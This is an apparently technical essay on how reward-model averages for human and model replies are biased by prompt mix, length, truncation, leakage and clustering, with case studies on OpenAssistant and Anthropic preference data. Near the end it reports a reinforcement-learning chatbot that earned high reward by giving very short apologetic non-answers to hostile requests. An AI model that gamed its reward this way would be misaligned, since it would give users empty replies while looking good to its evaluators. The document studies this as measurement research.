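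| | Casual prompts (average 0.4) | Technical prompts (average 1.6) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.76 |
| Held-out | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.12 |

The gap is 0.36, although there is no difference between the parts within either type. It comes entirely from the shares. For each type, one multiplies the change in its share by its average reward, then adds the results:

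(0.4 − 0.7) × 0.4 + (0.6 − 0.3) × 1.6 = −0.12 + 0.48 = 0.36

The mix of prompts can even hide a difference in the other direction. If the training replies scored 0.2 higher than the held-out replies on both casual and technical prompts, the training average would rise to 0.96, but the held-out average would still be 0.16 higher.

Technical replies might score higher because the reward model gives technical prompts a higher offset, or because people take more care over technical questions. In the second case, the held-out replies really are better on average, which might matter to someone choosing training data. But this would not show that people in the held-out conversations answered the same kind of question better.

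A random split would almost never produce shares this different. Suppose the 500 held-out replies come from 100 conversations, each entirely casual or entirely technical, and 70% of all conversations are casual. The standard error of the casual share is then about 4.6 percentage points, so a held-out share of 40% is more than six standard errors below 70%.

### Length, style and cut-off replies

If held-out replies are longer than training replies, a reward model that favours length will give them a higher average score. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that their reward models relied more on length and complexity for pairs they had not trained on than for pairs they had. The models could memorise the training pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply, but for new pairs they applied the general rule that longer is better. If a reward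 model was trained on the training part of a dataset, length bias may therefore affect its scores for held-out replies more than its scores for training replies.

Length can reflect real quality as well as error, because people often like the extra information in a longer reply. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that people preferred its best model's summaries to human-written ones. Controlling for length lowered the share who preferred the model's summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Comparing replies of equal length removes the reward model's length bias, but also any real benefit of the extra words, so researchers should report the gap both before and after adjusting for length.

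Length can also cause a gap through a technical fault. Many reward models take their score from a marker that ends the text. Huang and colleagues found that the values their models produced at earlier positions were almost always negative. In one example, the score at the final marker was 0.65, while most of the earlier values shown were below −4. These earlier values are meaningless because training never used them. If software cuts off long conversations and loses the marker, it may read one of these values as the reward. The part of the dataset with longer conversations would then get a lower average for reasons unrelated to reply quality. Counting the cut-off replies in each part is enough to detect the problem.

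### When the reward model has already seen the replies

Developers often train reward models on public datasets, and they may use a dataset's official training part but not its held-out part. The reward model has then learned from many of the training replies that a researcher later scores with it, but from none of the held-out replies. The effect on the averages depends on whether the human replies were the preferred or the rejected ones in the preference pairs.

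In each training step, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the preferred reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down with equal force. Suppose a reward model would score the preferred reply in a pair 0.8 above the rejected one if it had never seen the pair, but scores it 2.0 above after overfitting. If the increase of 1.2 is split evenly, the preferred reply's score has risen by 0.6 and the rejected reply's score has fallen by 0.6.

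If human replies are the preferred side in every pair, overfitting raises the training average by 0.6 and leaves the held-out average unchanged, so the training replies look better than they are. If human replies are always the rejected side, overfitting lowers the training average by 0.6, and the held-out replies look better by comparison. If human replies are preferred in 70% of pairs, the training average rises by 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24. With an even split, the average doesn't change, but the training scores spread further apart, so comparing only the averages would miss the leakage.

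Scores tend to move in these directions, but they don't always. A model can also widen the difference between the preferred and rejected replies by lowering only the rejected reply's score, and both scores can drift together with the prompt offset. Huang and colleagues saw the rewards of preferred summaries fluctuate during training instead of climbing steadily.

In a regression reward model, overfitting pulls each training reply's score up or down towards that reply's own rating. The average score of the training replies therefore moves towards their average rating. If the model already predicted that average correctly, overfitting creates no gap between the training and held-out averages.

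Verhoeven and colleagues measured how training on a preference pair affects a reward model's performance on that pair. They used two collections of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM and Community, with about 58,000 and 137,000 preference pairs. On each collection they trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They split the data by user, because a model trained on some of a person's pairs can learn that person's tastes and do better on the rest. For each pair, they then compared the performance of the 20 models trained on it with that of the five that were not.

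The models did better on the vast majority of pairs after training on them, but large improvements were rare because most pairs were easy even for models that had not seen them. Leakage can still shift an average reward a good deal while barely changing pair accuracy. For example, raising the predicted chance of the right choice from 90% to 99% changes few decisions, but it requires the score difference between the two replies to grow from 2.2 to 4.6.

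Training helped most on pairs where the user had a strong preference. This was partly by design in PRISM, where the loss used preference strength, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss did not use preference strength. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misuse of the model's capacity, since memorising would be more useful for difficult pairs.

The preferred reply was often very brief, sometimes a single word, in the pairs that the models got right only after training on them. The models also did badly on unseen pairs in which the person preferred a refusal. Leakage may therefore matter more for casual human conversation, which has many short replies, than for polished chatbot answers. This is an extrapolation, because chatbots wrote the replies in both collections. The estimates for single pairs are also rough, because each pair was left out of training in only five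 runs.

Reward models in larger projects have also overfitted. *Command A* (2025), a report on a chatbot for businesses, describes reward models as prone to heavy memorisation, with a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data. Its developers used a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, then a second stage with about 350,000 better ones. A single pass limits overfitting but does not rule it out, as the InstructGPT team found.

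It can be difficult to find out whether a reward model was trained on a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for documentation that the reward models they tested were trained on HelpSteer or HelpSteer2. Of their six main models, only the one from Tulu 3 was documented as trained on neither. Two were trained on HelpSteer2 and two on HelpSteer. The sixth, a Skywork model, was trained on data selected from a pool that included HelpSteer, but its developers did not state how much of HelpSteer they kept.

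### How large a gap chance can produce

Even a perfectly random split leaves some gap. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the held-out part contains 500 independent replies, the standard error of its average is

1.5 / √500 = 0.067

This is too small if several replies come from one conversation. They share a topic, often a writer, and much of their prompt, so their scores tend to be high or low together. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between conversations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives a standard correction from survey sampling. The variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect, where m is the number of replies per conversation:

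design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With conversations of five replies and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3, from 0.067 to about 0.116. The 500 replies carry as much information about the average as about 167 independent ones.

Real conversations vary in length, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for a clustered standard error that allows for this:

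SE(clustered)² = SE(simple)² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

Here n is the number of replies and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different replies from the same conversation, with scores s and s′. If such replies tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to language-model tests in which several questions share one passage. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the simple one of 0.44. On another, the two differed by only 10%, so researchers have to measure the effect in their own data.

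A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for reward scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured a closely related quantity, the between-prompt variance share, which is the fraction of variation that lies between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.65 across the reward models they tested on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Human ratings of the same replies had much lower shares, 0.26 on HelpSteer and about zero on HelpSteer2. These figures are only a guide, because successive turns in a conversation have overlapping but not identical prompts. With the same 500 replies, correlations of 0.34 and 0.65 would give standard errors of 0.103 and 0.127.

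The training average has a standard error too. Miller gives the usual formula for the difference between two independent averages:

SE(gap) = √(SE(training)² + SE(held-out)²)

If the training part has 4,500 replies, also in conversations of five, the clustered standard error is 0.039 for its average and 0.122 for the gap. The constructed gap of 0.36 is nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The correction would change the conclusion for a gap of 0.15, which passes the usual test of significance at 2.1 simple standard errors but not at 1.2 clustered ones.

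By the same calculation, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.34 in this example, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A non-significant result from 500 held-out replies is therefore weak evidence that the two parts are alike.

All these formulas need a reasonable number of conversations. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual intervals, including clustered ones, can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. A held-out part of 20 very long conversations could have thousands of replies and still give a poor estimate.

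### The Reddit summaries that OpenAI filtered out

Stiennon and colleagues made an early comparison between the average rewards of two sets of human text. They started with about 288,000 Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the effect of length on judgements of quality, and applied a few smaller filters, for example against profanity. This left 123,000 posts. They later scored the discarded summaries with their reward model and found that these averaged more than 0.5 lower than the summaries they had kept. They interpreted this to mean that the discarded summaries were about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred.

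The figure of 1.6 is a ratio of odds, equal to e^0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a summary that scores 0.5 higher than another has odds of about 1.6 to 1 of being preferred, which is a 62% chance, and the lower-scoring summary has a 38% chance. Reading "1.6 times less likely" as a fall from an even chance would give 50% divided by 1.6, or 31%, which overstates the difference.

Even the 62% figure applies only to two summaries whose scores differ by exactly 0.5. Scores vary within each group, and many discarded summaries presumably scored higher than many of the kept ones. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1.5, a randomly chosen kept summary would be preferred to a randomly chosen discarded one about 57% of the time.

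A more serious problem is that the kept and discarded summaries belong to different posts. The 62% figure assumes that the prompt offsets are equal on average in the two groups, but they may not be, because people probably write very short or very long summaries for different kinds of post. The groups also differ in length by design, so the comparison cannot show whether summaries score low because they are poor or because the reward model gives lower scores to short ones.

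With more than 100,000 summaries in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Leakage could have played a small part. The labelled comparisons included human summaries, so the reward model had probably trained on some of the kept ones and few of the discarded ones. But people preferred the human summary in some comparisons and the model's in others, so the effects on the scores would partly cancel. The team reports that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, which supports its interpretation. The result is decent evidence that the filter removed worse summaries, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

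At the end of training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human reference summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The InstructGPT team later did the same with its contractors' answers. If a developer shifts the scores so that the training replies average 0, the held-out average equals the gap between the two averages, and a reader could easily mistake it for an ordinary score.

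Huang and colleagues followed the same procedure in their reproduction. They scored all the reference summaries in the dataset used to train the summarising model, took the mean, and built the correction into the reward model's output layer as a constant. Their results also show why such a correction is necessary. They trained reward models of three sizes, using four random seeds for each size. The mean reward on the validation data averaged 2.1 for the smallest models, 0.9 for the middle ones and 4.8 for the largest. Among the four middle-sized models, the means had a standard deviation of 2.4, so raw averages from two models that differed only in their seeds could differ by several points on identical text.

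### Finding the cause of a gap

The checks below are roughly in order of cost, and each one makes the next easier to interpret.

After removing duplicates, a researcher should first pair each held-out prompt with a training prompt on a similar topic and at a similar point in the conversation, then compare only the replies to those prompts. Where close matches are rare, the researcher can have a reference chatbot answer every prompt in both parts, then subtract the reward for its reply from the reward for the human reply to the same prompt. In the constructed example, suppose the chatbot averaged 1.50 on the training prompts and 1.86 on the held-out prompts. The human replies would then average 0.74 below the chatbot's in both parts, leaving no gap. The chatbot must not have trained on either part of the dataset, since it might do better on familiar prompts, as one of the models in *RED* seems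 to have done.

The next step is to compare averages within strata, which are groups of similar replies, such as short replies to technical questions. If the gaps within the groups are near zero, the overall gap comes from the mix of replies. The researcher can then reweight both parts to the same mix and recompute the averages. Weighting the training replies in the example to 40% casual and 60% technical raises their average from 0.76 to 1.12. Broad groups can hide further differences, since one part's technical prompts may be harder than the other's. Narrow groups contain few replies, and testing 20 of them would produce one significant gap by chance on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a correction for this that covers every comparison, including any the user doesn't report.

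If a gap remains, researchers should score the same replies with an independent reward model, preferably one with a different base model and no training data in common with the first. Score scales differ, so they should divide each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores before comparing the gaps. If the gap disappears under the second model, that suggests leakage or a bias peculiar to the first. A gap that remains could still reflect length rather than quality, because many reward models favour long replies. Where the budget allows, a more direct test is to train the same reward model with and without those replies, as Verhoeven and colleagues did. The difference between a reply's two scores estimates the effect of leakage on that reply.

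Bootstrapping by conversation shows how much of the remaining gap could be due to chance. A program samples whole conversations at random from each part, with replacement, until it has as many as that part originally contained. It then recalculates the gap, including any weighting by strata, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Sampling single replies would break up the conversations and make the interval too narrow. If a few people took part in many conversations, the program should sample people rather than conversations.

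Human ratings are the most direct and most expensive check. Raters should see replies from both parts in random order, each with its prompt, without knowing which part it came from. Taking one reply per conversation avoids the clustering problem, and matching the prompts first keeps differences between the questions from affecting the ratings. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, about 175 replies from each part give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. Having three people rate each reply, as Meta did for *Llama 2* (2023), reduces the noise from individual raters. If the raters find no difference and none of the other checks explains the gap, the most likely cause is a bias that the reward models share, such as higher scores for a style that is more common in one part.

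## OpenAssistant's volunteer-written replies

OpenAssistant Conversations is the public dataset that comes closest to scoring human replies with a reward model. Volunteers wrote the assistant's side of the conversations, other volunteers ranked the replies, and the project trained reward models on the rankings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from over 13,500 volunteers. Of these messages, 69,614 are assistant replies. Language models wrote 8,576 messages, which are marked as synthetic so that researchers can leave them out.

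### How the volunteers built the conversations

OpenAssistant's conversations form trees. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, several others may each write a reply to it, and other volunteers then respond to those replies in the role of the user. Any path down from the opening prompt is a valid conversation, and replies with the same parent message are alternative answers to the same prompt. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of an opening prompt alone, and 10,968 are complete.

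In its guidelines, OpenAssistant asked writers to be friendly, to use verified information, to warn users about risky topics such as medicine, and not to paste in text from ChatGPT. Moderators searched for telltale phrases and banned people who pasted in ChatGPT text, though they could not catch every case. Rankers had to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. Anthropic's reward models did the opposite with the question about US elections.

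Volunteers also rated individual messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour and other traits. Unlike the rankings, these ratings help researchers compare replies to different prompts. If average reward differs between two parts of the dataset, researchers can check whether the volunteers' quality ratings differ in the same direction.

Several people ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the majority preferences from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. Suppose three of seven people rank the replies in the order A, B, C, two in the order B, C, A, and two in the order C, A, B. Five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer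 C to A, so no order can satisfy all three majorities. The method accepts the first two and skips the third, which gives the order A, B, C.

In practice, the merged order was often simply a majority vote of three people, because the settings listed with the paper allowed at most two replies to a message and required three rankings of each reply. These settings changed during the project.

Merging also widens the gaps between rewards, because a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same order. If 70% of people prefer one reply, a majority of three random people will prefer it 78% of the time. A perfectly calibrated Bradley-Terry model would score the two replies 0.85 apart after training on individual judgements, but 1.29 apart after training on majority votes.

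The volunteers were unrepresentative of chatbot users. In a survey with 270 responses, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A few people wrote a large share of the messages. Each message includes its writer's ID, so researchers can account for this when they calculate confidence intervals.

### The released reward models

OpenAssistant released its first reward models before its own data. Its *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* dates from 1 February 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model from Microsoft. It was trained on comparisons of web-research answers from OpenAI's WebGPT project, OpenAI's summary comparisons, a synthetic set of instructions and replies, and Anthropic's assistant dialogues.

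OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* reports this model's pair accuracy on validation data as 61.6% for WebGPT, 71.5% for summaries, 69.3% for Anthropic's dialogues and 99.9% for the synthetic pairs. All five models listed exceed 99.7% on the synthetic pairs. The developers suspected that some surface pattern revealed the correct answer, so high accuracy on these pairs is not evidence of good judgement.

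Two later models did learn from the volunteers' rankings: OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b-epoch-1* (2023) and OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), both posted on 11 April 2023. They have 6.9 billion and 1.4 billion parameters and start from Pythia, a family of open language models. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists the larger model's training data:

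| Dataset | Share used |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant rankings in English, Spanish, German and French | 90%, with 10% held out |
| Stanford Human Preferences (forum replies) | The training part |
| WebGPT comparisons | 95%, with 5% held out |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to a short passage) | Half |
| Anthropic's assistant dialogues | A tenth |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | A tenth |

A chart in OpenAssistant's *reward-model* project shows the accuracy of several Pythia models on held-out OpenAssistant pairs, on an axis marked from 75% to 90%. Accuracy in that range is high for human preference data. Merging several people's rankings probably helps, since a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's choice.

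Lambert and colleagues later ran all three models on older preference datasets for *RewardBench*, with these accuracies:

| Test set | DeBERTa (%) | Pythia 1.4B (%) | Pythia 6.9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 70.9 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 56.4 | 64.5 | 59.8 |
| Chatbot answers judged by people | 63.7 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 33.8 | 68.2 | 74.8 |
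| Summaries | 76.7 | 61.3 | 63.5 |

The DeBERTa model had no forum replies in its training data and ranked two thirds of those pairs incorrectly. The Pythia models, whose training mix included forum replies, did much better. Accuracy in scoring chatbot answers or summaries evidently did not carry over to what people write to each other.

Kilcher and colleagues used the usual Bradley-Terry loss over every pair of replies to a prompt, with an optional penalty to stop the scores from growing too large. This penalty affects the prompt offset by pulling the average score for each prompt towards zero, however good or bad the replies are. For example, two replies that differ by 2 points can score 1 and −1, or 4 and 2. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, but the squared scores add up to 2 in the first and 20 in the second, so a penalty on squared scores is smaller for the first.

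The training settings for one of the project's 1.4B models give this penalty a weight of only 0.001, but because nothing counteracts it, even a weak penalty can matter over a long training run. If it took full effect, it would bring the average reward over all the training replies close to zero.

### Which averages the models can give fairly

The 6.9B model was trained on about 90% of the ranked replies in its four languages, from a copy of the data made on 27 March 2023. OpenAssistant made the public training and validation sets from a copy dated 12 April and split the data differently, with 84,437 messages for training and 4,401 for validation.

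If the project drew the two splits independently, the reward model's training data included about 90% of the eligible replies in both the public training part and the public validation part. Leakage would then affect both averages about equally and create little gap between them, but both would include replies used to train the reward model. To average only over replies it wasn't trained on, a researcher would have to recreate the reward model's own held-out 10% or use trees that volunteers started after 27 March. Those later trees may differ in topic or in who wrote them.

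People wrote both sides of most of the OpenAssistant pairs, so overfitting should have little effect on the average score over all replies. But developers often train chatbots only on the best replies. Kilcher and colleagues, for example, trained one version of Falcon, an open language model, only on top-ranked conversation threads. A top-ranked reply is the preferred one in all its pairs, so an average over such replies is fair only for prompts that the reward model has not trained on.

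The DeBERTa model can score all the volunteers' replies without this problem, because none of them were in its listed training data. But it did poorly on forum replies, so its scores for human writing are doubtful, and a gap in its average scores would need support from the volunteers' quality ratings.

The public validation part has perhaps 2,800 assistant replies in about 500 trees. With the standard deviation of 1.5 and correlation of 0.5 used earlier, these are equivalent to about 860 independent replies, so the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as small as about 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues do not report average rewards for the volunteers' replies.

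### Reward against imitation

OpenAssistant's *Report (draft)*, created on 16 April and last edited the next day, uses the project's reward models to compare chatbots fine-tuned on different mixes of data. It is unfinished, with notes such as "need more elaboration" where explanations should be.

The team had four measures for each chatbot. Loss and accuracy measure how well it imitates reference replies from the validation data. Loss is lower when the chatbot gives the actual words a higher probability, and accuracy is the share of tokens it predicts correctly. The other two measures are the average rewards that the 6.9B and 1.4B reward models gave the chatbot's own replies. The team then calculated Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the chatbots in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed.

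| | Loss | Accuracy | 6.9B reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.95 | | |
| 6.9B reward | 0.62 | −0.50 | |
| 1.4B reward | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.88 |

Chatbots that were worse at imitating the reference replies therefore tended to get higher rewards. The draft does not give the number of chatbots, but the correlations suggest there were eight. With eight chatbots and no ties, a Spearman correlation must equal 1 minus an even number divided by 84, and all six correlations fit this formula (0.88, for example, is 1 − 10/84). The page also shows a set of 14 runs, but 14 chatbots without ties could not produce these values.

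Reward scores may reflect quality that measures of imitation miss, because the loss penalises a chatbot for every difference from the volunteer's wording, even when its answer is excellent. The team turned to reward scores because its own ratings of sample replies had suggested that accuracy was a poor guide to reply quality. Chatbots trained first on a mix of instruction datasets and then on OpenAssistant's conversations received the highest scores.

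The reward models may instead give higher scores to a style that the volunteers did not write in. Both reward models started from versions of Pythia already trained on GPT4All, a dataset of replies from ChatGPT. A chatbot that sounded more like ChatGPT than like a volunteer could have a higher loss and a higher reward without being any more useful. The correlation of 0.88 between the two reward models is not evidence against this, because models with such similar training would probably share a bias.

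Results from the finished paper fit either explanation. A 30-billion-parameter chatbot trained by reinforcement learning rated higher than its fine-tuned counterpart when language models judged the answers (1068 against 979), but it solved fewer problems on a programming test (15% against 20%). Kilcher and colleagues had trained their reward models on rankings of human replies, whereas InstructGPT's were trained on rankings of a chatbot's own output. Training on human replies is an advantage for scoring human replies, but Kilcher and colleagues suspected that it made their reward models less useful for reinforcement learning.

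Eight chatbots are also too few to rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.62 runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.92, and the smaller reward model's correlation with loss is much weaker. The draft does not specify whether every chatbot's loss came from the same validation data, which matters because some text is easier to predict. The figures are good evidence that the two reward models ranked the chatbots similarly, but they only weakly support the claim that better imitation lowers reward. Blind human ratings of the same chatbots' replies would be the way to choose between the two explanations.

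### What replaced it for training reward models

Newer preference data produce better reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on several datasets and tested the results on RewardBench. The model trained on OpenAssistant scored 79.1%, and the one trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset scored 88.8%. Most of the difference came from difficult chat questions (59.2% against 80.3%) and safety (76.0% against 92.8%). On older preference datasets, the two scored about the same (66.7% and 66.5%). Wang, Dong and colleagues used RewardBench itself to tune how their model combined its five ratings, which probably raised its score a little but is unlikely to explain a gap of almost ten points.

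Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, call OpenAssistant and Anthropic's dialogues the first generation of general preference data. They criticize OpenAssistant mainly for limited quality control over volunteers and for simple prompts with little variety. Their own dataset has 40,476 comparisons, including programming and science questions judged by people with relevant qualifications. Agreement between annotators is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the team calculated it after keeping only the three closest judgements on each pair and removing pairs with large disagreements.

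Reward-model developers have adopted newer datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, including data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) combines HelpSteer3-Preference with about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork series. Researchers still use OpenAssistant, for example as a test dataset in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026).

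Synthetic data is also cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled preference pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. They trained chatbots directly on such pairs, without a reward model. For helpfulness, the synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at each matched budget up to $1,000.

The newer datasets contain few replies that people wrote. Human annotators wrote 5.9% of the responses in HelpSteer2, and language models wrote all of those in HelpSteer3-Preference. Verhoeven and colleagues describe replies from 21 language models in PRISM and from one in Community. A researcher scoring volunteers' replies today can use an older, weaker reward model trained on similar text, or a stronger one trained mostly on chatbot answers.

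## Anthropic's preferred and rejected assistant replies

In Anthropic's assistant dialogues, crowdworkers wrote the user's messages and language models wrote the replies, so an average reward for this dataset describes model output. At each turn, the crowdworker chose between two replies, so "preferred" means only that the crowdworker chose that reply over one alternative.

Bai and colleagues gave the crowdworkers two kinds of task. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help, chose the more helpful reply and continued from it. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the published pairs label the other reply as preferred. These conversations continue from the more harmful reply and tend to get worse.

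The helpfulness conversations form three subsets. The replies in the base subset came from an early assistant that had not learned from human preferences. In the rejection-sampling subset, the same kind of assistant usually wrote 16 replies at a time, and a reward model selected among them. The replies in the online subset came from assistants that Anthropic trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly every week. Nearly all the harmlessness conversations used the early assistant.

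### Average rewards in the four subsets

In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAssistant's 6.9B reward model, which was trained on volunteers' rankings, to score both replies in 8,207 test pairs. The preferred replies averaged 50.3 and the rejected ones 45.4.

These scores are probably on a scale from 0 to 100, so their order and relative size are meaningful, but the logistic formula does not apply to them directly. They cannot be raw Bradley-Terry scores, because a difference of 4.9 would then imply that people prefer the higher-scoring reply over 99% of the time, and no reward model comes close to that on this dataset.

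Baheti and colleagues also scored a reference model's replies to the same test prompts. The reference model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained on this dataset.

| Subset | Pairs | Preferred | Rejected | Reference model | Preferred minus reference | Rejected minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, base | 2,210 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 0.0 | −4.8 |
| Helpfulness, base | 2,278 | 40.3 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 3.8 | −2.2 |
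| Helpfulness, rejection sampling | 2,634 | 50.5 | 45.3 | 41.5 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Helpfulness, online | 1,085 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 49.4 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| All | 8,207 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 44.7 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

Preferred replies score higher than rejected ones within each subset, but the labels do not reliably predict scores across subsets. Rejected replies in the online subset average 59.4, while preferred replies in the helpfulness base subset average 40.3. Chance cannot explain a 19-point gap between groups of this size. Someone who trained a chatbot only on preferred replies would include many that score well below the rejected replies they left out.

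### Better models or different prompts

The online replies came from better-trained assistants, which is one reason to expect higher scores. But each subset also has its own prompts, and the crowdworkers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers' work improved, and that experienced workers may have drifted towards more unusual conversations.

The same early assistant wrote the replies in the harmlessness and helpfulness base subsets, but the preferred replies average 14.5 points higher in the harmlessness subset. The reference model's average is 18.3 points higher there, so the different kinds of conversation in the prompts are enough to explain the whole gap.

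In the helpfulness subsets, the prompts and the better source models both seem to explain part of the rise in scores. From base to online, the average score for preferred replies rises by 21.3 points. The reference model's average rises by 12.9 points on the same prompts, although the model stays the same, so about 60% of the increase is associated with the prompts. The better source models would account for the remaining 8.4 points. After this correction, rejected online replies (10.0 points above the reference) still score higher than preferred base replies (3.8 points above it).

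The correction is only approximate. A prompt includes the assistant's earlier turns, and in the online subset a better assistant wrote them. The reference model may have written better replies there because it had better examples to follow. If so, subtracting its score removes some of the source models' real advantage. Subtraction also doesn't cancel a prompt offset exactly if a logistic function was used to convert the scores to the 0–100 scale.

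Human comparisons give more direct evidence that the source models improved. When crowdworkers compared replies within the same conversation, they clearly preferred the online assistants to the early one. Bai and colleagues also trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, one on base comparisons only and the other on an even mix from all three stages. People preferred the assistant trained on the mix. Neither result shows how large the improvement is on Baheti and colleagues' scale. Researchers could measure that by having all the source models answer the same opening messages, which contain no earlier assistant turns, then scoring the replies and having people rate them blind.

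### Dropping replies with negative advantage

Baheti and colleagues' main purpose was to train chatbots on existing replies, using only those that were better than the reference model could be expected to produce. Their filter has four steps:

1. The reference model writes one reply to each of 280 validation prompts, and OpenAssistant's smaller 1.4B reward model scores these replies.
2. A small network, attached to the reference model, learns to predict that score from the prompt alone. Its prediction, V(x), estimates the reward the reference model would earn on prompt x.
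3. The reward model scores the preferred reply to each of about 143,000 training prompts, and the researchers subtract the prediction to get the advantage, r(x, y) − V(x).
4. They drop every reply with a negative advantage.

Suppose a reply scores 45 on a prompt where the reference model is expected to score 55. Its advantage is −10, so the filter drops it. A reply that scores 40 where the reference model is expected to score 30 has an advantage of +10 and stays, despite its lower reward. A fixed reward threshold could not drop the first reply and keep the second.

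Subtracting the prediction also removes prompt offsets, as far as the small network has learned to predict them. But 280 prompts with one reply each are very little training data. Hasanaliyev and colleagues had far more, and their predictions still left about half or more of the variation unexplained. Baheti and colleagues' network probably learned to distinguish broad types of prompt, such as hostile requests and ordinary questions, but missed much of the remaining variation.

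The filter dropped about 46,000 preferred replies, or roughly a third. The cut-off was the reference model's expected reward, so the dropped replies were not necessarily bad. A stronger reference model would have raised the cut-off and removed more. If the reference model's replies had had the same distribution of scores as the dataset's, about half would have fallen below the cut-off.

Baheti and colleagues read the 50 preferred replies with the lowest advantages to see what the filter was removing. Of these, 26 were unsafe, with offensive statements or malicious advice, and 2 more contained inappropriate opinions. The other 22 were also not of high quality. An automatic classifier flagged 118 of the 1,000 lowest-advantage replies as offensive.

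The audit is good evidence that the lowest scores pick out bad replies. It covers only the extreme end of the 46,000, though, and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much rarer such replies were among those the filter kept. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, provide a rough baseline. They read a random tenth of the preferred replies in the harmlessness conversations, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them into three categories:

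| Category | Share (%) | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8 | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5 | Fails to answer, for example with nonsense or a request for clarification |
| Harmful | 43.7 | Gives the harmful answer or opinion, but less badly than the alternative |

Harmlessness conversations make up about 27% of the dataset. If the helpfulness conversations had no harmful preferred replies, about 12% of all preferred replies would be harmful. A random 50 would then include about 6 harmful replies, far fewer than the 26 to 28 found among the 50 lowest-scoring replies. But if all 50 came from harmlessness conversations, the filter would have done only slightly better than picking from those conversations at random. The two teams also used different definitions of harmful, and only one person judged each reply in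 Chehbouni and colleagues' audit.

These figures also make the harmlessness subset's high average harder to interpret. Its preferred replies average 54.8, against 40.3 for helpfulness replies from the same assistant, although Chehbouni and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the preferred replies they sampled were harmful or unhelpful. A chatbot that Baheti and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with the 1.4B reward model may help explain why. It learned to give very short replies, and in their published examples it answers several hostile requests by apologising and saying that it does not understand. It averaged 64.0 on the harmlessness prompts, well above the preferred replies. Such answers do no harm, so high scores may be reasonable, but an average of these scores is a poor measure of how well an assistant handles difficult requests.

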